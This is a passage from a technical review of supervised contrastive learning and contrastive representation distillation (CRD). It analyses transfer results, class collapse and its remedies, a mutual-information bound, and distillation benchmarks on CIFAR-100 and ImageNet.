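| CIFAR-100 | 85.90 | 84.93 | 84.27 | 86.49 | 87.28 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 75.90 | 74.70 | 75.15 | 76.50 | 76.26 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 63.50 | 63.15 | 58.04 | 64.36 | 60.46 |
| Cars | 91.30 | 89.57 | 91.69 | 90.01 | 91.78 |
| Aircraft | 88.10 | 80.80 | 84.09 | 84.22 | 88.68 |
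| VOC2007 (objects) | 84.10 | 85.36 | 85.17 | 86.27 | 85.18 |
| DTD (textures) | 73.20 | 76.86 | 74.60 | 76.76 | 74.26 |
| Pets | 89.20 | 92.35 | 93.47 | 93.48 | 93.12 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.10 | 92.34 | 91.04 | 93.84 | 94.91 |
| Flowers | 97.00 | 96.93 | 96.00 | 97.20 | 96.97 |
| Mean, as published | 84.81 | 84.67 | 84.27 | 85.77 | 85.67 |

The published means are slightly lower than the plain averages of the columns, which are 85.52, 85.07 and 84.85 for the ResNet-50. The order is the same with both.

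Of the three ResNet-50 encoders, SupCon has the highest ImageNet accuracy but the lowest mean across the 12 transfer datasets. With either architecture, it beats cross-entropy on five datasets and loses on seven. SimCLR, which scored 70.2% on ImageNet, has the highest mean and the best result on seven of the 12 datasets, a point one NeurIPS reviewer asked to have highlighted in the paper. SupCon's 8.5-point lead over SimCLR on ImageNet therefore did not carry over to transfer, and the paper does not support claim (b), although it may seem to make that claim.

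The evidence that SupCon transfers worse than cross-entropy is also weak. SupCon's mean is lower only because of SUN397, where it trails by about five points with a ResNet-50 and four with a ResNet-200. Without that dataset, its mean would be 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than cross-entropy's. Khosla and colleagues call the methods "on par" and name architecture as the dominant factor. Moving from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-200 raised the published means by 1.1 points for cross-entropy and 1.4 for SupCon, which is consistent with their view.

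The result may depend on the type of task, since all 12 tests are classification tasks. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations* (2021) starts from the opposite observation, that contrastive encoders transfer better than cross-entropy ones to various tasks, particularly object detection. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked how SupCon would do on detection.

### The trade-off between accuracy and transfer

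The 12-dataset test used only fine-tuned encoders. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested both fixed embeddings and fine-tuned encoders. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. The losses did not include SupCon, but they did include cosine softmax, a form of cross-entropy that, like SupCon, compares vectors of length 1.

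Networks trained with plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, but their fixed embeddings were generally the best for other datasets. Cosine softmax reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but logistic regression on its fixed embedding scored 36.7% on Cars and 62.0% on Food, compared with 60.3% and 74.6% for cross-entropy. After fine-tuning, cosine softmax averaged 85.1% over eight datasets and cross-entropy averaged 86.2%. Networks trained with different losses differed mainly in their last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a great deal.

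Even after fine-tuning, cosine softmax scored much lower on SUN397, with 56.9% against 63.4%, and SupCon had a similar drop. Comparing vectors of length 1 can't fully explain this, because SimCLR does that too and had no such drop.

Kornblith and colleagues explain the pattern by class separation, which they measure as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{within}}{\bar d_{total}}$$

where $\bar d_{within}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{total}$ the average over all images. It was 0.349 for cross-entropy and 0.641 for cosine softmax. Across losses, its rank correlation with transfer accuracy was −0.93.

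Their best evidence comes from changing only the temperature of cosine softmax. At 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was 74.9%, class separation was 0.236 and accuracy on Cars was 62.9%. At 0.05 the three figures were 77.6%, 0.634 and 38.6%, and at 0.08 they were 77.6%, 0.770 and 25.7%. Between the last two settings, ImageNet accuracy did not change but accuracy on Cars fell another 13 points, so high ImageNet accuracy is not itself what harms transfer.

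Greater separation does help when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Pets was the only dataset where slightly more separation consistently helped, and 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. SupCon's ResNet-50 also beat cross-entropy on Pets, though its ResNet-200 did not.

This may also explain a result in the SupCon paper's supplement. Khosla and colleagues discarded the final layer of a network trained with cross-entropy and trained a new one on the frozen encoder, again using ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7%, and they concluded that cross-entropy's representations "are not robust". Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that cross-entropy gave the worst embedding for relearning ImageNet's classes, although it gave the best for most other datasets.

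### Class collapse

Class separation is greatest when all images of a class have the same embedding, which researchers call class collapse. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proved that the SupCon loss reaches its minimum exactly when every class collapses and the classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex. This simplex is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For K classes, every pair of corners has cosine similarity −1/(K−1). The proof assumes that the classes are equally large, the embedding space has enough dimensions, and the encoder can place each training image anywhere.

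The result is plausible because the gradient of $L_{out}$ keeps pulling until all positives are equally close. But Graf and colleagues proved that cross-entropy has the same minimum when the length of the embeddings is limited. The two losses differ in how close training gets to that minimum. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SupCon produced tighter classes and an arrangement nearer to the simplex than cross-entropy did, and it classified new images better.

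Classes can collapse even when the loss does not pull their members together. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses a loss whose only positives are views of the same image and whose negatives come only from other classes. At its minimum, each class also collapses to a single point, and these points form the corners of a simplex.

A collapsed embedding is ideal for the training classes, but if every dog has the same embedding, no classifier that uses it can tell a terrier from a poodle. In practice, collapse is incomplete. The theorem concerns training images, and Graf and colleagues left out the projection network. Khosla and colleagues apply the loss to the projection network's output but keep the embedding that goes into it, so the embedding can retain detail that the 128-number output has lost.

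Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured the loss of detail by training encoders on images labelled with broad classes, freezing them and fitting a linear classifier to finer classes. On CIFAR-10, the broad classes were animals and vehicles, and the fine ones were the dataset's standard ten. SupCon scored 51.8%, while InfoNCE, the self-supervised contrastive loss, scored 77.6% using no labels to train the encoder. On CIFAR-100, with 20 broad classes and 100 fine ones, SupCon scored 56.1% and InfoNCE 60.5%. On TinyImageNet, with 67 broad classes, the gap was one point. Chen and colleagues reason that collapse is easier with fewer classes. Training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes should therefore leave more detail in the embedding, which fits the near-tie in the 12-dataset test.

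### Remedies

Chen and colleagues add a second term that pushes images of the same class apart. Its positive is another view of the anchor, and its negatives are other images from the anchor's class. A weight $\alpha$ balances this term against SupCon. On CIFAR-10, low weights left the classes collapsed, a narrow middle range spread out the images within each class, and high weights spread all the images uniformly, so the classes were no longer distinct.

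Besides spreading a class out, training must place similar images close together. An encoder that can place images anywhere could swap two images of the same class without changing the loss, so terriers and poodles might end up thoroughly mixed. Data augmentation helps keep similar images together, and removing it lowered the score by 35.4 points. Chen and colleagues also train an autoencoder to reconstruct the images, and they append its embedding to the contrastive one.

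SupCon averaged 59.4% over five datasets. Adding the new loss term raised the average to 66.7%, and the full method, which also uses the autoencoder's embedding, reached 70.5%. InfoNCE, which doesn't use labels, averaged 67.6%. The new term alone therefore only brings SupCon roughly level with an encoder trained without labels, and the autoencoder's embedding is needed to do better.

Other remedies change which examples count as positives or add a different penalty. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 method that treats only an anchor's nearest neighbours within its class as positives. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) has the encoder output a probability distribution for each image and penalises distributions that depart from a uniform spread over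 the sphere. It reports classification accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the ordinary versions of SimCLR and SupCon, but this accuracy does not measure transfer.

Lee and colleagues themselves study the simplest remedy, a weighted sum of SupCon and the self-supervised loss. They prove that for every weighting the best arrangement belongs to one family, governed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $m$ classes of $n$ images each, two images of the same class have similarity

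$$1 - \delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1}$$

For two classes of two images, $\delta = 0$ gives a similarity of 1 within each class and −1 between classes, which is complete collapse. At $\delta = 0.5$ the similarities are 0.67 and −0.83. At $\delta = 1$ both are −0.33, so the labels no longer affect the arrangement. Images of the same class are never further apart than images of different classes. Minimising only the term that Chen and colleagues add does not guarantee this.

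The proof requires the embedding to have almost as many dimensions as there are training images. For ImageNet that is over a million, while SupCon's embedding has 2,048. Lee and colleagues still saw the predicted behaviour in experiments with fewer dimensions than the proof requires, and weightings that balanced the variance within classes against the variance between them improved transfer.

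## Contrastive representation distillation

CRD uses a loss similar to SupCon's, but compares a student's embeddings with its teacher's instead of comparing embeddings within one network. The CRD experiments can test claim (c), that a student also gains its teacher's ability to transfer when it copies the teacher's embedding.

### What output probabilities leave out

In ordinary KD, the student learns to match the teacher's softened class probabilities. Tian and colleagues object that the loss is a sum of terms that each involve the teacher's and student's values for only one class. No term depends on how two classes vary together across images, such as whether the scores for goat and horse tend to rise at the same time. They compare this to image generators trained with squared error, which produce blurry pictures because the loss treats the output values as independent.

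A student that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly on every image would also match these correlations, so the objection matters only for students that match the probabilities imperfectly, as small students usually do. Tian and colleagues plotted the difference between the teacher's and the student's correlations among class scores for three teacher-student pairs, and it was smallest with CRD.

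KD also requires both networks to output probabilities over the same classes, so it can't, for example, transfer features from a network for photographs to one for sound. Tian and colleagues therefore match embeddings instead.

### The critic

The teacher's and student's embeddings of the same image form a positive pair, and their embeddings of two different images form a negative pair. A function called the critic takes a pair $(T, S)$ and estimates the probability that it is positive:

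$$h(T,S) = \frac{\exp\big(g^T(T)\cdot g^S(S)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(g^T(T)\cdot g^S(S)/\tau\big) + N/M}$$

Here $g^T$ and $g^S$ are linear maps that bring both embeddings to the same size, 128 numbers, and scale them to length 1. $N$ is the number of negatives per positive, $M$ is the number of training images and $\tau$ is the temperature. Training keeps the teacher frozen and adjusts the student and the critic to maximise

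$$L_{critic}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{pos}\big[\log h(T,S)\big] + N\,\mathbb{E}_{neg}\big[\log(1 - h(T,S))\big]$$

SupCon's loss measures each candidate's score as a share of the total for all candidates, while the critic scores each pair separately. The student also learns from the true labels through a cross-entropy loss, to which the CRD term is added with a weight of 0.8.

A batch of 64 images contains few negatives, so CRD keeps a memory buffer with a 128-dimensional vector for every training image, saved from earlier batches. It draws 16,384 negatives from this buffer for each anchor. Using 4,096 negatives instead changed the error rate by less than 0.1 points.

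The negatives in CRD can be any other images or only images from other classes. The main results use the latter, so CRD does not push apart two pictures of goats, but unlike SupCon it does not pull them together either.

### A lower bound on mutual information

Tian and colleagues prove that this objective, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the teacher's and student's embeddings. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty in another, as *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) puts it. In symbols,

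$$I(T;S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(T,S)}[\log r], \qquad r = \frac{p(T,S)}{p(T)\,p(S)}$$

The numerator of $r$ is the probability of the pair when both networks receive the same image. The denominator is its probability when they receive two images drawn independently. If the embeddings were statistically independent, $r$ would always be 1 and the mutual information would be 0.

Suppose there are $N$ negative pairs for every positive one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given pair is positive is

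$$q = \frac{p(T,S)}{p(T,S) + N\,p(T)\,p(S)} = \frac{r}{r+N}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log q = -\log(1 + N/r)$. Dropping the 1 can only make the right-hand side larger, so $\log q \le \log r - \log N$. Rearranging this and averaging over positive pairs gives the bound:

$$I(T;S) \ge \log N + \mathbb{E}_{p(T,S)}[\log q]$$

A pair that is 12 times more likely under the joint distribution than under independence has a log ratio of log 12 = 2.48. With 4 negatives per positive, $q$ is 12/16, and the pair contributes 1.386 − 0.288 = 1.10 to the bound. With 100 negatives, $q$ is 12/112, and the pair contributes 4.605 − 2.234 = 2.37. More negatives tighten the bound because the dropped 1 matters less as $N/r$ grows.

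The bound cannot exceed log N, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. This ceiling is 1.39 for 4 negatives and 9.70 for 16,384. The InfoNCE bound, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), has a similar ceiling. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), the true mutual information probably exceeds that ceiling for inputs like natural images.

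One difficulty remains, because $q$ is unknown. The best possible critic equals $q$, but it changes whenever the student does. Tian and colleagues get around this by adding the critic's second term, $N\,\mathbb{E}_{neg}[\log(1-h)]$, to the bound. The term is never positive, so the result is still a lower bound, and a worse critic only lowers it further:

$$I(T;S) \ge \log N + L_{critic}(h)$$

The student and critic can therefore train together on the same objective. The bound stays nearly as tight, since the added term is never below −1 with the best critic. This holds because $N\log(1+r/N)$ is at most $r$, and $r$ averages 1 over independent pairs.

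### Compressing networks

Tian and colleagues compared CRD with KD and other distillation methods on CIFAR-100, using 13 teacher-student pairs. The teacher and student had the same style of architecture in seven pairs and different styles in six. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of the pairs. WRN is a wide residual network, labelled with its depth and width, and MobileNet and ShuffleNet are compact designs.

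| Teacher → student | Teacher | Student alone | KD | CRD | CRD + KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 75.61 | 73.26 | 74.92 | 75.48 | 75.64 |
| resnet110 → resnet32 | 74.31 | 71.14 | 73.08 | 73.48 | 73.75 |
| resnet32x4 → resnet8x4 | 79.42 | 72.50 | 73.33 | 75.51 | 75.46 |
| vgg13 → vgg8 | 74.64 | 70.36 | 72.98 | 73.94 | 74.29 |
| vgg13 → MobileNetV2 | 74.64 | 64.60 | 67.37 | 69.73 | 69.94 |
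| ResNet50 → vgg8 | 79.34 | 70.36 | 73.81 | 74.30 | 74.58 |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNetV1 | 75.61 | 70.50 | 74.83 | 76.05 | 76.27 |

CRD beat KD on all 13 pairs. To the authors' surprise, KD came second overall, and none of the other newer methods beat it consistently. Methods that match intermediate layers did worst when the architectures differed. With a vgg13 teacher, attention transfer, which matches where in the image the two networks respond, lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy to 59.40%, more than five points below its accuracy without a teacher.

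The paper's headline figure is a "57% average relative improvement" over KD. For each teacher-student pair, Tian and colleagues divide CRD's lead over KD by KD's lead over the student trained alone, then average the ratios. In accuracy, CRD's average lead over KD is 1.1 points. The 57% average falls to 40% without one pair, resnet32x4 and resnet8x4, where KD gained only 0.83 points and CRD another 2.18, a ratio of 263%.

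CRD's consistent lead also depends on using labels to choose the negatives. Tian and colleagues tested two options on five teacher-student pairs: allowing any other image as a negative, or excluding images from the anchor's class. The exclusion raised accuracy by an average of 0.81 points. Without it, CRD scored below KD on three of the five pairs, though on one by only 0.03 points. CRD beat InfoNCE on four pairs with the exclusion but on only two without it.

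On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the student scored 69.75% without distillation, 70.66% with KD and 71.17% with CRD. The teacher scored 73.31%, so KD closed 0.91 points of the 3.56-point gap and CRD closed 1.42.

CRD was less useful when the teacher and student trained at the same time. Across eight teacher-student pairs, students did about equally well with CRD and KD, but teachers always did better with KD. Tian and colleagues suggest that feature-based methods work poorly when the teacher is not yet good.

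### Transfer of the distilled embeddings

The test of claim (c) uses students distilled on CIFAR-100. Tian and colleagues froze each student and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of images from STL-10, which has ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. With a WRN-40-2 teacher and a WRN-16-2 student, they got these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student alone | KD | CRD | CRD + KD |
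|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 31.5 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 35.5 |

Distillation improved transfer, but the teacher's embedding transferred worst of all, even though the teacher was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a student trained without distillation. The distilled student therefore cannot have gained its better transfer by copying the teacher's. This makes claim (c) wrong about the mechanism, at least for this teacher and student, the only pair for which the paper gives the teacher's transfer scores. Tian and colleagues suggest that the teacher's embedding may be biased towards its original task. This would fit the trade-off that Kornblith and colleagues found between class separation and transfer, but the distillation paper does not measure class separation.

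Across five teacher-student pairs and both transfer datasets, CRD improved transfer by an average of 4.9 points over the student alone, and KD by 1.4. On CIFAR-100, the dataset used for distillation, the same pairs gained 3.3 points with CRD and 1.9 with KD. CRD's advantage over KD was therefore larger on the new datasets.

CRD, alone or with KD, had the best transfer score in seven of the ten settings. Factor transfer had the best score in the other three, although it had scored below KD on CIFAR-100 for the same pairs. As with SupCon, accuracy on the training task was a poor predictor of which method would transfer best.

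### Depth images and ensembles

Tian and colleagues transferred knowledge from colour to depth using pairs of colour and depth images of the same indoor scenes. The teacher was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's colour photographs, and the student was a five-layer network for depth images. After distillation, they fine-tuned the student, rather than keeping its embedding fixed, to label each pixel of a depth image with the kind of object it showed. The student labelled 56.4% of pixels correctly from a random start, 58.9% after KD, 60.8% after FitNet, which regresses the student's features on the teacher's, and 61.6% after CRD.

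CRD also did better than the other methods when the teacher received only the brightness of an image and the student only its colour. The teacher was a classifier in both experiments, so neither tested a case where KD cannot be used.

For an ensemble of teachers, CRD adds up one contrastive loss per teacher. Eight WRN-16-2 teachers reduced the CIFAR-100 error of a student with the same architecture from 26.7% to 23.7%, compared with 24.5% for the single larger WRN-40-2 teacher. For a ResNet-20 student, eight teachers reduced the error from 30.9% to 28.3%. CRD gave a lower error than KD for every number of teachers tested.

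### Whether mutual information explains the gains

Tian and colleagues conjecture that CRD works because it transfers all the information in the teacher's embedding. A few months earlier, *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) had questioned this kind of explanation for self-supervised losses. Scrambling an embedding with an invertible function does not change mutual information, but it can make the embedding useless to a linear classifier. Tschannen and colleagues argue that the success of these losses depends heavily on the encoder's architecture and the form of the critic.

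The objection is especially strong for distillation, because the teacher and student are both deterministic functions of the image. On a finite training set, even an untrained student has the maximum possible mutual information with the teacher if it gives every image a different embedding. Training can then only change how easily the critic, which uses linear maps and a dot product, can match the pairs.

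Other evidence supports this view. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) cites findings that better estimators of mutual information do not give better embeddings. CRD's own ablation also fits the theory poorly. The proof requires negatives drawn independently of the anchor, but CRD does best when it excludes the anchor's class from the negatives, which breaks that condition. *Unsupervised Video Representation Learning by Bidirectional Feature Prediction* (2020) similarly reports that, for video, deliberately hard negatives invalidated the bound but were necessary for decent results.

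*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) still analyses InfoNCE and related losses as bounds on mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues propose metric learning as an alternative explanation, in which the loss works because it places matching examples close together and others far apart. This explanation is compatible with choosing negatives by label. CRD's measured gains do not depend on which explanation is correct.

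### The cost of the memory buffer

Tian and colleagues report that CRD adds about 12% more computation for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Its buffer takes around 600 MB, and they found that training slows only from 1.75 to 1.67 epochs per hour. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) reports less favourable figures of 655 MB for each of the two networks and 19 milliseconds per batch on CIFAR-100, compared with 8 for KD. The buffer grows with the dataset, so a billion training images would need 512 GB per network.

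Their own method, DCD, takes its negatives from the current batch and trains as fast as KD, finishing ImageNet training in about 72 hours, compared with 88 for CRD. It also adds a term that makes the similarity between student embedding A and teacher embedding B agree with the similarity between student embedding B and teacher embedding A. DCD alone scored below CRD on 12 of the 13 CIFAR-100 pairs, but when both methods were combined with KD, DCD scored higher on eight.

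DCD alone scores lower than CRD, which Giakoumoglou and Stathaki link to CRD's larger pool of negatives. Labels may matter more, since CRD uses them to exclude images of the anchor's own class from the negatives and DCD does not. Tian and colleagues also tested a version of CRD without this exclusion on five teacher-student pairs, and DCD scores higher on three of them.

Wang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling*, also use no buffer and leave out pairs that the teacher assigns to the same class. For resnet32x4 and resnet8x4, their loss gave 76.44% accuracy using whole images from the current batch, about a point above CRD. Also comparing parts of images at several scales raised this to 77.43%.

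### Later methods

CRD is no longer among the most accurate distillation methods. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ResNet-18 student reaches 71.17% accuracy on ImageNet with CRD, 71.61% with ReviewKD (which matches features across several layers), 71.70% with DKD, and 71.99% with their own method. On CIFAR-100, DKD and ReviewKD each beat CRD on most teacher-student pairs.

DKD's results are relevant to the original complaint about KD because DKD uses only the output probabilities, splitting the KD loss into one part for the correct class and one for the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) lists eight methods from 2021 to 2024 that distil a WRN-40-2 into a WRN-40-1, with accuracies from 74.58% to 76.44%. CRD had scored 74.14% on this pair. NTCE-KD, which also uses only the outputs, scored highest. KD's weakness in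 2019 therefore came at least partly from how it used the probabilities, not only from what they leave out.

Where other researchers have rerun CRD's experiments, they have got similar results. In *Representational Difference Distillation*, Mugisha and Irakiza (2026) reran the pair that had inflated the 57% figure and got 75.45% for CRD and 72.93% for KD, close to the original scores. Their new method, which concentrates the loss on images where the two networks' embeddings differ most, scored 75.58%. They call this on par with CRD because each score comes from a single run.

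Mansourian and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues with pioneering contrastive distillation, which researchers have since applied to image segmentation, medical images, sentence embeddings and the compression of CLIP. Most direct comparisons with CRD measure accuracy on the dataset used for distillation, but Giakoumoglou and Stathaki repeated the transfer test. DCD with KD scored 72.5% on STL-10 and 36.2% on TinyImageNet, only 0.3 and 0.7 points above CRD with KD.
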